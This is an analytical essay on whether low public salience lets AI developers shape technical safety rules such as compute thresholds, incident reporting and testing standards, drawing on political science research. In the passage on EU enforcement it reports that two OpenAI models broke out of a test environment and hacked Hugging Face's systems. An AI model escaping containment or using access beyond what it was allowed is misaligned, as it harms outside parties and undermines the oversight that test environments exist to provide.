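# Low public salience and industry influence over technical AI safety rules

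## Quiet politics and where technical AI safety rules are written

In political science, quiet politics means policymaking on issues that few voters follow. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, popularized the term. He studied company takeovers in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) and concluded that business usually gets the rules it wants when the public isn't paying attention, but loses much of this advantage once the public starts to care. The opposite is noisy politics, in which politicians expect voters to notice the outcome.

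Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on details that most people will never hear of. The European Union's AI Act places extra safety duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and EU law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold is a technical AI safety rule, meaning a detailed requirement that determines what a safety duty amounts to in practice. Other examples are the required method for testing a model and the definition of an incident that a developer must report. Many voters have views on AI, but very few have a view on whether the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. If Culpepper's thesis carries over from takeover law, the companies that build the models should have the most influence over such details. It may not carry over, because the public is worried about AI as a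 technology, and takeover law never raised a worry of that kind.

### Culpepper's argument

The thesis depends on an issue's salience, which Culpepper defines as "its importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", in a passage quoted in *Quiet politics*, an online review of the book. People have limited time and attention, as the political science site Good Authority points out, so an issue gains salience partly at the expense of others. A voter can worry about AI and still rank it well below rent or health care. Even a voter who ranks AI first may never have heard of a compute threshold, so AI as a whole can be highly salient while a particular AI rule has almost no salience.

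Culpepper measured salience by how much newspaper coverage an issue received. This is a reasonable proxy, since politicians also use the news to judge what voters are likely to notice, but it is imperfect because newspapers print stories that most readers skip. Surveys that ask people to name the country's most important problem reflect voters' priorities more directly, but they are too coarse to pick up concern about a technical rule.

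Culpepper mainly compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against the wishes of its managers. The buyer can then reorganise or liquidate the company, with grim consequences for its employees, as the book's opening chapter, *Corporate Control and Political Salience*, notes. Some of the four countries ended up with permissive rules and others with restrictive ones, but Culpepper found that in each country the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often over substantial political opposition. This explanation did better than two rivals, which were that the party in government decides and that shifting coalitions of interest groups decide. Social Democratic parties in several countries, for example, readily switched sides on corporate governance, according to the chapter *The Noisy Politics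 of Executive Pay*. The evidence consists of interviews and reconstructed sequences of events in a handful of cases, which is suited to explaining how managers won but can't establish how often they win in general.

Learning takeover law takes effort and opposing managers means a fight, and neither wins politicians votes if voters are not paying attention. Parties of left and right therefore leave the subject to people who already know it. On this account, managers benefit most from a strong lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise, and less from campaign donations. Reporters who cover the subject need someone to explain it and supply a good quotation, and Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, observes that businesspeople are well placed to do both.

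Business can also gain influence through informal working groups. In 1997 the Peters Committee, chaired by a former chief executive, met to write a voluntary code of corporate governance for the Netherlands. The association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange had seats, but the unions did not. Dutch companies essentially ignored the committee's forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper interprets it as serving the managers' first priority very well, because their takeover defences stayed in place.

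These tools become less effective when voters start to follow an issue. Parties then have a reason to build their own expertise, business reporters have a reason to learn the technicalities, and managers become one voice among many. Executive pay is the contrasting case. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021), the introduction to a set of studies that revisited the thesis ten years on, gives a Swiss example. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, revelations followed that managers received high pay even in cases of obvious failure. Campaigners launched a popular initiative on executive pay in 2006. Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013.

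In his closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He places this claim between the views of scholars who think voters ultimately set economic policy and those who think concentrated wealth defeats all opposition. Voters can discipline business, but only on a few issues at a time because their attention is limited.

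Some evidence for the pattern comes from outside corporate governance. *Influence, affluence and media salience* draws on 183 expert surveys with lobbyists connected to 41 EU policy issues. Groups with more money had more influence, and the size of that advantage depended on how much news coverage the issue received. Because the data come from lobbyists, they partly reflect insiders' perceptions of influence.

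Culpepper classifies rule-making by its salience and by whether it happens in formal institutions, such as legislatures and agencies, or informally, through committees and private agreements. The table shows the four combinations, using the names from the adaptation in *Quiet Politics, Trade Unions, and the Political Elite Network* (Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Grau Larsen, 2021).

| | Informal rule-making | Formal rule-making |
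|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Social partner bargaining: unions and employers negotiate in public view | Partisan contestation: parties compete for votes over the outcome |
| **Low salience** | Private interest governance: organised interests largely write their own rules | Bureaucratic network negotiation: organised interests bargain with officials |

Business should do best under private interest governance, where neither voters nor officials stand in the way, and worst under partisan contestation. Ibsen and colleagues relabel the columns "extra-parliamentary" and "parliamentary", because in Denmark a wage agreement between unions and employers is highly formal even though parliament plays no part. AI standards are similarly hard to classify, because private bodies write them under elaborate procedures and they can then carry legal weight.

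### What later work changed

Morgan and Ibsen argue that people make issues salient, by setting agendas from above or mobilising from below, and they dispute the idea that some issues are quiet by nature. Their best example is Britain's membership of the European Union. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, but within a few years it was the defining issue of British politics. Culpepper accepts part of this argument but holds that some subjects, such as immigration and income tax, are characteristically salient almost everywhere. The disagreement matters less for technical rules, because Morgan and Ibsen themselves say that noisy politics becomes less likely the more technical an issue gets, and that some technical standards are relatively unlikely ever to become highly salient. They argue that finance always had the potential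 to become noisy because it affects so many people. AI as a whole seems to have the same potential, but a clause in a test protocol seems closer to a technical standard.

An issue can also get little public attention while a related one is loudly debated. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary was loudly nationalist on culture and immigration and taxed foreign banks heavily, while its arrangements with foreign carmakers continued out of public view. Similarly, a government could hold heated debates about AI while leaving the detailed safety rules to a small group.

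Unions can also use quiet politics. In Denmark, the metalworkers' union and the main industrial employers' association work together on a wide range of issues through overlapping seats on boards and commissions. Ibsen and colleagues mapped about 38,000 people in positions of potential influence in 2013 and found a core of 423. Some union leaders belong to this core, but only if they represent an industry that the economy depends on, hold views acceptable to business, and know how to keep politics quiet. Unions in the public sector and construction lack that access, so they have more reason to campaign publicly. The Danish case suggests that low salience favours whoever has expertise and access to decision-making. In AI that will often be the developers, though a safety researcher on the right committee could benefit too.

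Managers also lose influence when the public stops trusting experts or when business is divided. During the campaign over Britain's exit from the EU, the politician Michael Gove said that people had "had enough of experts". Culpepper sees this attitude as a direct threat to business, whose place on expert committees depends on other people's deference. The threat is limited because populist parties in office make backroom deals as readily as others do. Division may do more damage. In the same campaign, most of the largest British firms wanted to stay in the EU but some well-known manufacturers wanted to leave, so business had no single voice. Business can also lose when it is united. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because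 the issues that unite business are often the ones voters care about.

Public attention does not always hurt business. Companies sometimes seek it, as German banks did when they campaigned successfully for looser capital requirements. Businesses also have structural power, which is influence that comes from governments' dependence on their investment and requires no lobbying. Culpepper thinks political scientists neglected structural power for years and should now give it much more attention.

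### Participation, influence and harm

Discussions of industry power often fail to distinguish three claims: that industry participates more than any other group, that it changes the resulting rule, and that the changed rule is worse for the public. Each claim can be true without the next, and each needs different evidence.

Participation is the easiest to establish, because researchers can count meetings, written comments and committee seats. These counts show who had the opportunity to shape a rule, but not what they did with it. High counts may even be a sign of weakness, if many companies are taking part to oppose a rule that officials adopt anyway.

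Industry influence means a change in a rule that would not have happened without the efforts of the regulated firms. To show it, a researcher needs to know what the firms wanted before the bargaining began and what the draft said before and after they intervened. The researcher also needs to rule out other explanations, such as officials having already planned the change or consumer groups having asked for the same thing. Even the deletion of a rule that an industry disliked proves little by itself. EU legislators once dropped restrictions on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) from a directive on investment funds, and the outcome was stricter regulation. Researchers can also overlook structural power, because when officials soften a rule for fear of losing investment, no letter or meeting records the reason.

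Showing that industry influence harmed the public also requires comparing the actual rule with a feasible alternative by some standard of the public interest. That comparison can be contestable, as it is in Culpepper's cases. Managers who kept out hostile takeovers protected their own positions, but they may also have protected the wage and pension agreements they had made with employees. Deborah Mabbett's *In Defence of Quiet Politics* gives a British example in which industry pressure could well improve policy. Associations in the market for older people's housing have asked for regulation of bad practices because they fear that such practices will undermine demand.

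Regulatory capture, the strongest charge, combines influence with harm. It means that an industry has, by its own efforts, directed regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has argued for a demanding standard of proof, notably in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss. A rule that matches a firm's wishes does not prove capture, because a regulator acting in good faith could have chosen the same rule. Carpenter's work on the US Food and Drug Administration shows that an agency may approve a large company's drugs faster without favouring the company, because it has dealt with the company many times and has less to find out.

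Even the Peters Committee does not fully meet this standard. The membership list shows who participated. Their influence is plausible, but proving it would require evidence that the Dutch government would otherwise have legislated against takeover defences. Whether the result was harmful depends on one's view of hostile takeovers. The evidence for most claims about AI rules is weaker, since the rules are newer and researchers have access to fewer of the drafts and private exchanges.

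### The places where AI safety rules are made

Statutes are the most visible source of AI safety rules. Legislators debate them, vote on them and defend them at elections, so an AI statute can become a partisan issue. But legislators seldom settle the details. They use phrases such as "state of the art", or they let an agency adjust a number later. The European Commission, for example, can amend the AI Act's compute threshold without a new act of parliament.

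In the United States, agencies would normally write much of the detail through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and must consider them before it issues a final version. The proposal and comments go into a public file called the docket. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this procedure in September 2024, when it proposed that companies report regularly on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone may comment, but in practice a person has to know that the docket exists and understand what the proposal would change. Notice and comment is a form of what Culpepper calls bureaucratic network negotiation, but with a public record.

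Standards committees are less visible to the public, and of all the regular venues they come closest to private interest governance. They consist largely of technical experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the result. In Europe, the committee JTC 21 writes harmonised standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores one must prove compliance another way, which gives the committee's wording much of the force of a legal rule.

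A code of practice falls somewhere between a standard and an agency rule. The EU's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it under the Commission's supervision, with contributions from developers, academics and campaign groups.

Some AI safety arrangements are never published in full. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing AI models, announced agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement described the agreements in general terms and did not include their text. Such agreements can determine what testers may examine and for how long, and outsiders have no draft to comment on.

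### One duty, from statute to test method

The duty to report serious incidents shows how one requirement passes through several of these venues. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises such models. Elected politicians negotiated the Act. Newspapers across Europe covered the final talks in December 2023, and campaigners and trade associations followed every round, but their attention went mostly to the Act as a whole and to a few disputed subjects such as facial recognition, rather than to incident reporting.

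A separate article defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Small choices of wording affect which events count. If a model causes a power cut and engineers restore supply within hours, a company could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The definition also excludes near misses, such as when a model helps someone plan an attack that the police then prevent. The people likely to notice such points are Commission lawyers, legislative staff, the developers' policy teams and a few specialists in campaign groups and universities.

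The code of practice adds deadlines. A developer that signs it agrees to make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other harms. It also agrees to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Act's own definition does not mention such breaches. The duty therefore became wider in at least one respect at a stage that had a much smaller audience than the statute, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the quiet politics thesis. Developers, independent academics and campaign groups followed the drafting, and a few specialist reporters covered it, but most voters would not have known about it.

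The last step is the method for finding incidents. A developer has to decide which records of its model's activity to keep, how many of them to examine, and how strong a suspicion must be before the model counts as a cause. A company whose staff review a large sample of records every day will report a very different number of incidents from one that waits for customers to complain, even though both have the same legal duty. For testing before release, the Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the field has few settled protocols, so the developer's own engineers make much of the choice. Their audience is the AI Office and perhaps a hired outside evaluator. Officials depend on the company for nearly everything they know about the matter, which can lead to information capture, where a firm gains control over a decision through the volume and complexity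 of the information it supplies. The incident reports go to the AI Office, which must protect the business secrets in them, so a journalist or independent researcher would have very little evidence of what a company's method had missed.

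## The view that industry writes the rules the public does not watch

On one view, AI safety rules fit Culpepper's thesis even better than takeover law did, because the companies have a larger advantage in knowledge. A legislator who wants to understand takeover defences can read the law and ask a lawyer. An official who wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon needs the model, computing power to test it, and people who can design the tests. The companies the rule will bind have most of these.

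### How knowledge turns into influence

Companies can also decide how much information to share. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), one AI policy expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Another said that companies show officials selected examples of responsible use, which makes regulation look less necessary. University researchers could provide a check, but many lack the computing power to study large models and depend on the companies for it.

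Hiring experts into government would solve only part of the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes two gaps in officials' knowledge. Agencies often lack staff who understand current systems, and even expert staff don't know how companies use the technology in practice, such as how engineers adjust a model after release or what trade-offs managers accept. Officials who recognise these gaps ask the companies for help. A company's answers may be accurate and still favour it, because it can choose which problems to describe and which solutions to present as normal.

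A debate about technical details favours whoever produces the data. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics. An expert at a British think tank said such debates turn a political question into a technocratic one and sideline groups with a stake in the answer. Very few people could join an argument about which records of a model's activity would reveal a near miss, though most could form an opinion on whether a company should report one.

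Few people outside the industry have a reason to take part anyway. Dickinson relies here on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that a small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large public whose members each have little. Suppose a stricter test would delay every new model by a month. A developer can estimate what the delay would cost and will pay engineers and lawyers to attend every meeting about the test. A citizen might gain a slightly lower risk of an accident, but would have to spend weeks learning the subject for a negligible chance of changing the result. Campaign groups can pool citizens' efforts, but they have to raise money from people who have the same weak incentive to contribute.

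Lobbying records fit this account. According to figures that Wei and colleagues collected, industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. These figures measure how much industry participated, which does not show how much influence it had.

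### What experts and news reports have recorded

The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and give an early picture of how companies might use these advantages. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company can do this by publishing its own safety policy, which then becomes the starting point for regulation. Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and briefings. Ten covered academic capture, in which industry funding shapes research, and nine covered information management, mostly the withholding of important facts. Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with more material than they could assess.

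Most interviewees feared that industry would capture US policy, but did not think it had already done so. They feared that the result would be weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some public goals at the expense of others. They also disagreed about what those public goals were. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but interviewees named 14 goals in all, including innovation and competitiveness, so two experts could disagree about whether the same rule was captured.

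The counts have limits. No rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, and Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, and this probably affected the answers.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence in news reports instead. It listed 27 mechanisms in five categories.

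| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking industry jobs, or owning part of a regulated company |
| Market influence | 4 | Industry consortia setting standards without other affected groups |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing law, retaliating against whistleblowers |
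| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, running publicity campaigns, playing down risks |

They then applied the list to 100 news stories. Twenty-five came from a collection shared among researchers, and 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final talks on the AI Act. They found 249 instances, most commonly of epistemic and discourse influence, followed by elusion of law. Almost half of the stories also contained a justification for the companies' behaviour, most often the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

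Influence can appear in the news only if a reporter finds out about it and an editor thinks it worth publishing. If the quiet politics thesis is right, the most effective lobbying will seldom be reported. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories that researchers had shared but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The gap probably has more to do with how the stories were selected than with how much lobbying took place, because the researchers' collection was meant to cover regulation and attempts to capture the debate. Publicity campaigns are meant to attract attention, so a sample of news will tend to overstate their share.

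The sample shows that companies use a wide range of tactics, and it records the arguments they make in public. It is weaker evidence about technical AI safety rules, because the instances of elusion mostly concern antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Labelling the stories also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each story, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they state that their study does not measure how much of it occurs or what causes it.

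### Shaping beliefs before anyone drafts a rule

Companies may have their largest effect earlier, when officials are deciding what a sensible rule would look like. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Some privacy techniques can help a company avoid data laws. In federated learning, for example, users' devices do part of the training, so the company can argue that it never collected their data. Companies can also use safety techniques to help change the law, by steering officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

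Their main example is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Several developers have promised to add specified safeguards if a test shows a dangerous capability. Such promises can substitute for legal duties only if the tests are reliable, and the companies describe them as rigorous. When legislators propose binding duties, however, the companies stress that the science is immature. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in a 2023 submission. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when writing about SB 1047, California's proposed safety bill. Governments and universities then work on better tests, which makes the voluntary promises more credible while binding rules are postponed.

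The companies could be right on both points, since a test may detect one danger well and miss another. The field has few settled protocols, so a company that would profit from delay may also be giving sound advice. Yew and Judge show that it is convenient for developers to argue that the field is immature. They do not show that any legislature delayed a rule because of this argument, nor do they argue that the techniques fail to protect people. Their closest example is open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. Google asked in 2021 for the AI Act to exclude it, and the final Act exempts many open-source systems. Non-profit software groups also wanted an exemption, so Google's request may not have changed the outcome.

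The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* presents the companies' change of position as evidence of bad faith. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against SB 1047. A company can support regulation in general and oppose a particular bill without contradicting itself. Still, the episode suggests that a company's general support for regulation is a poor guide to how it will respond to a specific bill.

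*Beyond formal politics* (Heinrich, 2024) gives a more general account of this kind of influence, which Heinrich calls epistemic business power. Companies have it when their public communication shapes what policymakers, voters, journalists and experts believe, or what policymakers think the others believe. Heinrich argues that companies can change salience by helping to decide which subjects people regard as political problems, whereas research on lobbying usually treats salience as a condition companies have to accept. She expects this power to be greatest when a company is economically important, spends heavily on communication and can present itself as the solution to a recognised problem.

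Her case is the asset manager BlackRock, whose chief executive's annual letters moved from corporate strategy to climate change, pensions and the future of capitalism. An employee of a German member of parliament told her that their office had cited BlackRock to lend legitimacy to sustainable finance. She doesn't try to establish causation, and she also describes cases where financial firms' influence fell short. Banks could not talk British policymakers out of stricter regulation after the financial crisis, and BlackRock's statements on climate provoked a backlash from Republican politicians in the United States.

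AI developers seem to meet Heinrich's conditions, since they are prominent and well funded and can present themselves as the people who best understand the danger. They also have ready access to the press. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which journalists quoted corporate figures far more often than anyone else, and no campaign group or other civil society source was among the 25 most quoted. Officials who already believe that only AI's developers can judge its risks will need little persuading when they start to draft a test method.

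### Rules too weak, or rules that keep rivals out

People who expect industry to dominate disagree about what it will do with its influence. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared weak rules. They described companies trying to raise the AI Act's compute threshold so that fewer models would qualify, and to widen its open-source exemption. Another fear was that companies would shift duties from developers to the businesses that deploy their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports this last concern with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator sets minimum safety standards for the creator of a general-purpose system, for the specialist who adapts it, or for both. A weak standard for the specialist alone can leave the product less safe than no standard at all, while suitable standards for both make it safer. A likely reason is that the creator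 can do less and leave the specialist to make up the shortfall. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how a rule that looks like progress could reduce safety.

Dickinson has the opposite worry, that established companies will welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He builds on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A large developer can promote its own internal procedures as best practice, knowing that competitors with other designs or less money will struggle to copy them. If a testing duty costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion will spend 0.05% of it on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million will spend half.

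Only three of the 2024 interviews touched on competition, and two of those experts doubted that regulatory barriers to competition were a serious concern. One said companies were not seeking such barriers because they had yet to make a commercial success of their products. That reason no longer holds. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Some people who warn that regulation protects incumbents also have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation helps them avoid regulation.

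Both fears can be justified by the same rule. If a law turns the leading developers' current practice into a legal minimum, those developers have nothing new to do, while other developers have to catch up. The disagreement matters more for policy. The AI Now Institute objects to voluntary, industry-led arrangements, whereas Dickinson would mostly leave AI to general law and the courts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise cites the influence of regulated firms as a reason not to create a central AI regulator.

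### What should happen if this view is right

If both strict and weak rules count as proof of industry control, no evidence could ever count against it. The view becomes testable once it is tied to what particular companies wanted beforehand and to how many people were watching. It then implies the following:

- Very few voters should know about particular rules, however worried they are about AI as a whole.
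- Companies should outnumber other participants by a wider margin as the work becomes more technical, with the widest margin in standards committees.
- Drafts should move towards positions that companies had already stated, most of all at the stages with the smallest audience. The duty to report cybersecurity breaches in the EU code of practice is a partial exception.
- When a particular rule attracts public attention, companies should lose ground on it while still getting their way on obscure parts of the same law. General alarm about AI should not be enough to produce this effect.
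- Established developers that mainly want to escape a duty should ask for high compute thresholds and broad exemptions. Those that want to burden smaller rivals should ask for low thresholds and for standards that copy their own procedures.
- If Heinrich is right about beliefs, officials should be repeating the companies' description of the problem before lobbying on any bill begins. Companies should also seek publicity when they think they can control the story, which a simple version of quiet politics would not lead anyone to expect.

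## The view that experts, officials and rival firms limit industry

Sceptics of the view that industry controls technical AI safety rules argue that low salience helps anyone with expertise and access, which can include civil servants, competing developers and AI safety researchers as well as corporate lobbyists. They doubt the view's assumptions that officials know little, that companies want much the same thing, and that nobody else with technical knowledge takes part.

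### Officials with expertise of their own

In the takeover fights Culpepper studied, managers won partly because politicians had no reason to learn the subject. Civil servants, however, study obscure subjects as part of their job, whether or not voters care about them. *Policy Design Below the Political Radar* (Simstich, 2025) points out that two bodies of research therefore make opposite predictions. Scholars of quiet politics expect business to be strongest when salience is low, while scholars of bureaucracy expect expert officials to be strongest then.

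Simstich examines a single case, the German law on single-use plastics. A 2019 EU directive required producers of items such as takeaway cups to help pay for cleaning up litter, but left national governments to design the scheme. In March 2021, according to the trade news service Plasteurope, seven German trade associations proposed that the private sector run it, which they said would burden companies much less. The German Federal Government's *Draft Act of the Federal Government* instead gave the Federal Environment Agency the power to impose a levy on producers. Trade associations protested that this broke a promise to spare companies new burdens during the economic crisis, but the Bundestag passed the *Act on the Single-Use Plastics Fund* (2023).

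Simstich argues that officials can restrict business power if they have the expertise to support a different design from the one business wants, and if their organisation has a strong interest of its own in that design. Without that interest, they would have little reason to oppose the companies, and they would need the expertise to answer the companies' technical objections.

The evidence is better than for most claims about industry influence, because the associations stated their position before the government published its draft, and the draft went against them. But Simstich chose the case because it departs from what quiet politics predicts, so it shows that officials can win, but not how often. She also places it outside business's "home turf". Environment officials had regulated waste for decades, whereas in AI testing the companies start with most of the knowledge.

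Medicines may be a closer comparison, since drug companies also know their products better than anyone else at first. In *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, Onoda and Benoit used about 150 interviews and data on salience to study drug regulation in France, Japan and the United Kingdom. They argue that when an agency has lasting superior expertise, officials try to keep the subject quiet and companies raise its salience to bring in politicians, which reverses their usual roles. Agencies that were well insulated from business then proved more vulnerable to political intervention than less insulated ones. If AI agencies became as expert as drug regulators, developers might start taking technical disputes to the press. However, drug regulators can keep a product off the market until the company hands over its trial data, and no AI agency has a comparable power.

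Officials out of public view don't always resist industry, either. The Strategic Management Society's *How quiet political connections drive corporate influence* (2025) summarises a study by T. L. He, which found that companies gained most in government procurement from ties to less visible officials. Awarding contracts is different from writing rules, and He's study leaves regulation to future research, but the finding is evidence against presuming that less visible officials are generally independent of industry.

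### What the AI agencies have to work with

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also demand documents, and the AI Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, which makes it riskier for a company to mislead officials about its models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

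The EU team that enforces the AI Act is small for the task. It had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). About a week earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to a Chinese news report (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By October, the Commission was being criticized for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

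The United States has less of what Simstich's argument requires. The successor to the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the center as in disarray. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the center stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. Former officials also said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials there.

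CAISI has depended on developers' cooperation for access to their models. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because the government settled its testing arrangements largely in confidence. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described that process in August. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework the same month but had not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

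It is also doubtful that CAISI has an organisational interest in limiting industry. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, whereas an environment agency has a mandate that regularly conflicts with what producers want. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, but critics quoted by ABC News fear that it will soften its findings in deference to the industry.

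OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support, which a company that wanted ignorant regulators would be unlikely to do. But a stronger federal testing body also gives developers an argument against stricter state laws, so the request is weak evidence that OpenAI wants well-informed regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute has far more money than CAISSI but has also relied on developers' consent to test their models. An agency with the British institute's resources and the AI Office's legal powers would come much closer to meeting Simstich's conditions than any of the three does now.

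### What companies wanted from the AI Act

If businesses wanted very different rules, officials could choose among their positions. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, provide the most systematic evidence on this. They used responses to a public consultation the Commission held between February and June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, they excluded those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who gave no identity. That left 505, about 40% of them from companies and business associations.

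Respondents rated a series of statements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and his co-authors measured concern by averaging six answers about the dangers of AI, such as threats to safety and discriminatory outcomes. They measured how strict respondents wanted regulation to be by averaging another six answers, about mandatory requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy, human oversight, information on a system's purpose, and liability and safety. The table gives the scores that their statistical models predict for each group.

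| Group | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than any other group, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. The gap between the groups may be larger than the ratings show, because many campaign groups answered near the top of the scale and could not indicate how much stricter they wanted the rules to be.

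The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which Tallberg and colleagues measured with an index of start-ups, investment and business activity. The predicted stringency score for a business falls from about 4.4 to 4.1 between the lowest and highest scores on that index, and its predicted concern score falls from about 4.1 to 3.8. They had expected this because they thought companies in such countries have more to gain from an open European market, while other groups there have seen more of the technology's drawbacks. The finding counts against the argument that industry's influence is limited. Businesses most favour light rules in the countries where governments have most reason to worry about losing AI investment, so structural power and lobbying probably push in the same direction.

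The study also does not show a split between the technology sector and other businesses. Technology companies and their associations appeared somewhat less worried about AI, but the difference was only marginally significant, and their views varied more. They scored 4.06 on stringency, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results show what respondents preferred but not whose preferences prevailed. The questions were also broad, so a company could rate human oversight as very important and still oppose every specific proposal about who must provide it. And because the responses predate ChatGPT, they provide little evidence of how today's leading developers differ from one another.

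### Developers on opposite sides

Those developers have since disagreed openly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes and then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, called for it to pass. Anthropic endorsed a narrower California bill, SB 53, in 2025. That summer Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. People and companies on the two sides have since funded rival super PACs.

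Political scientists have good reasons to expect such divisions to weaken business. Mach, David and colleagues (2021), in *From Quiet to Noisy Politics*, add business unity to Culpepper's two conditions for business influence, low salience and informal institutions. In their example, Swiss banks and large companies made a private agreement in 1961 that protected their firms against foreign buyers, after a court ruling had put an existing defence at risk. Close ties between the boards of banks and industrial companies made the agreement possible. Since the 1990s Swiss business leaders have become more divided and lost much of their direct influence, although the largest companies have partly offset this loss through structural power.

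Divisions among companies help officials. If one developer calls a test impossible and another already runs it, an official no longer needs to take the first company's word. Governments can also play companies off against each other. Culpepper cites Scott James's study of British banking reform after the financial crisis. Once it was clear that the government would impose structural changes on the large banks, each bank stopped defending their shared interests and concentrated on its own problems.

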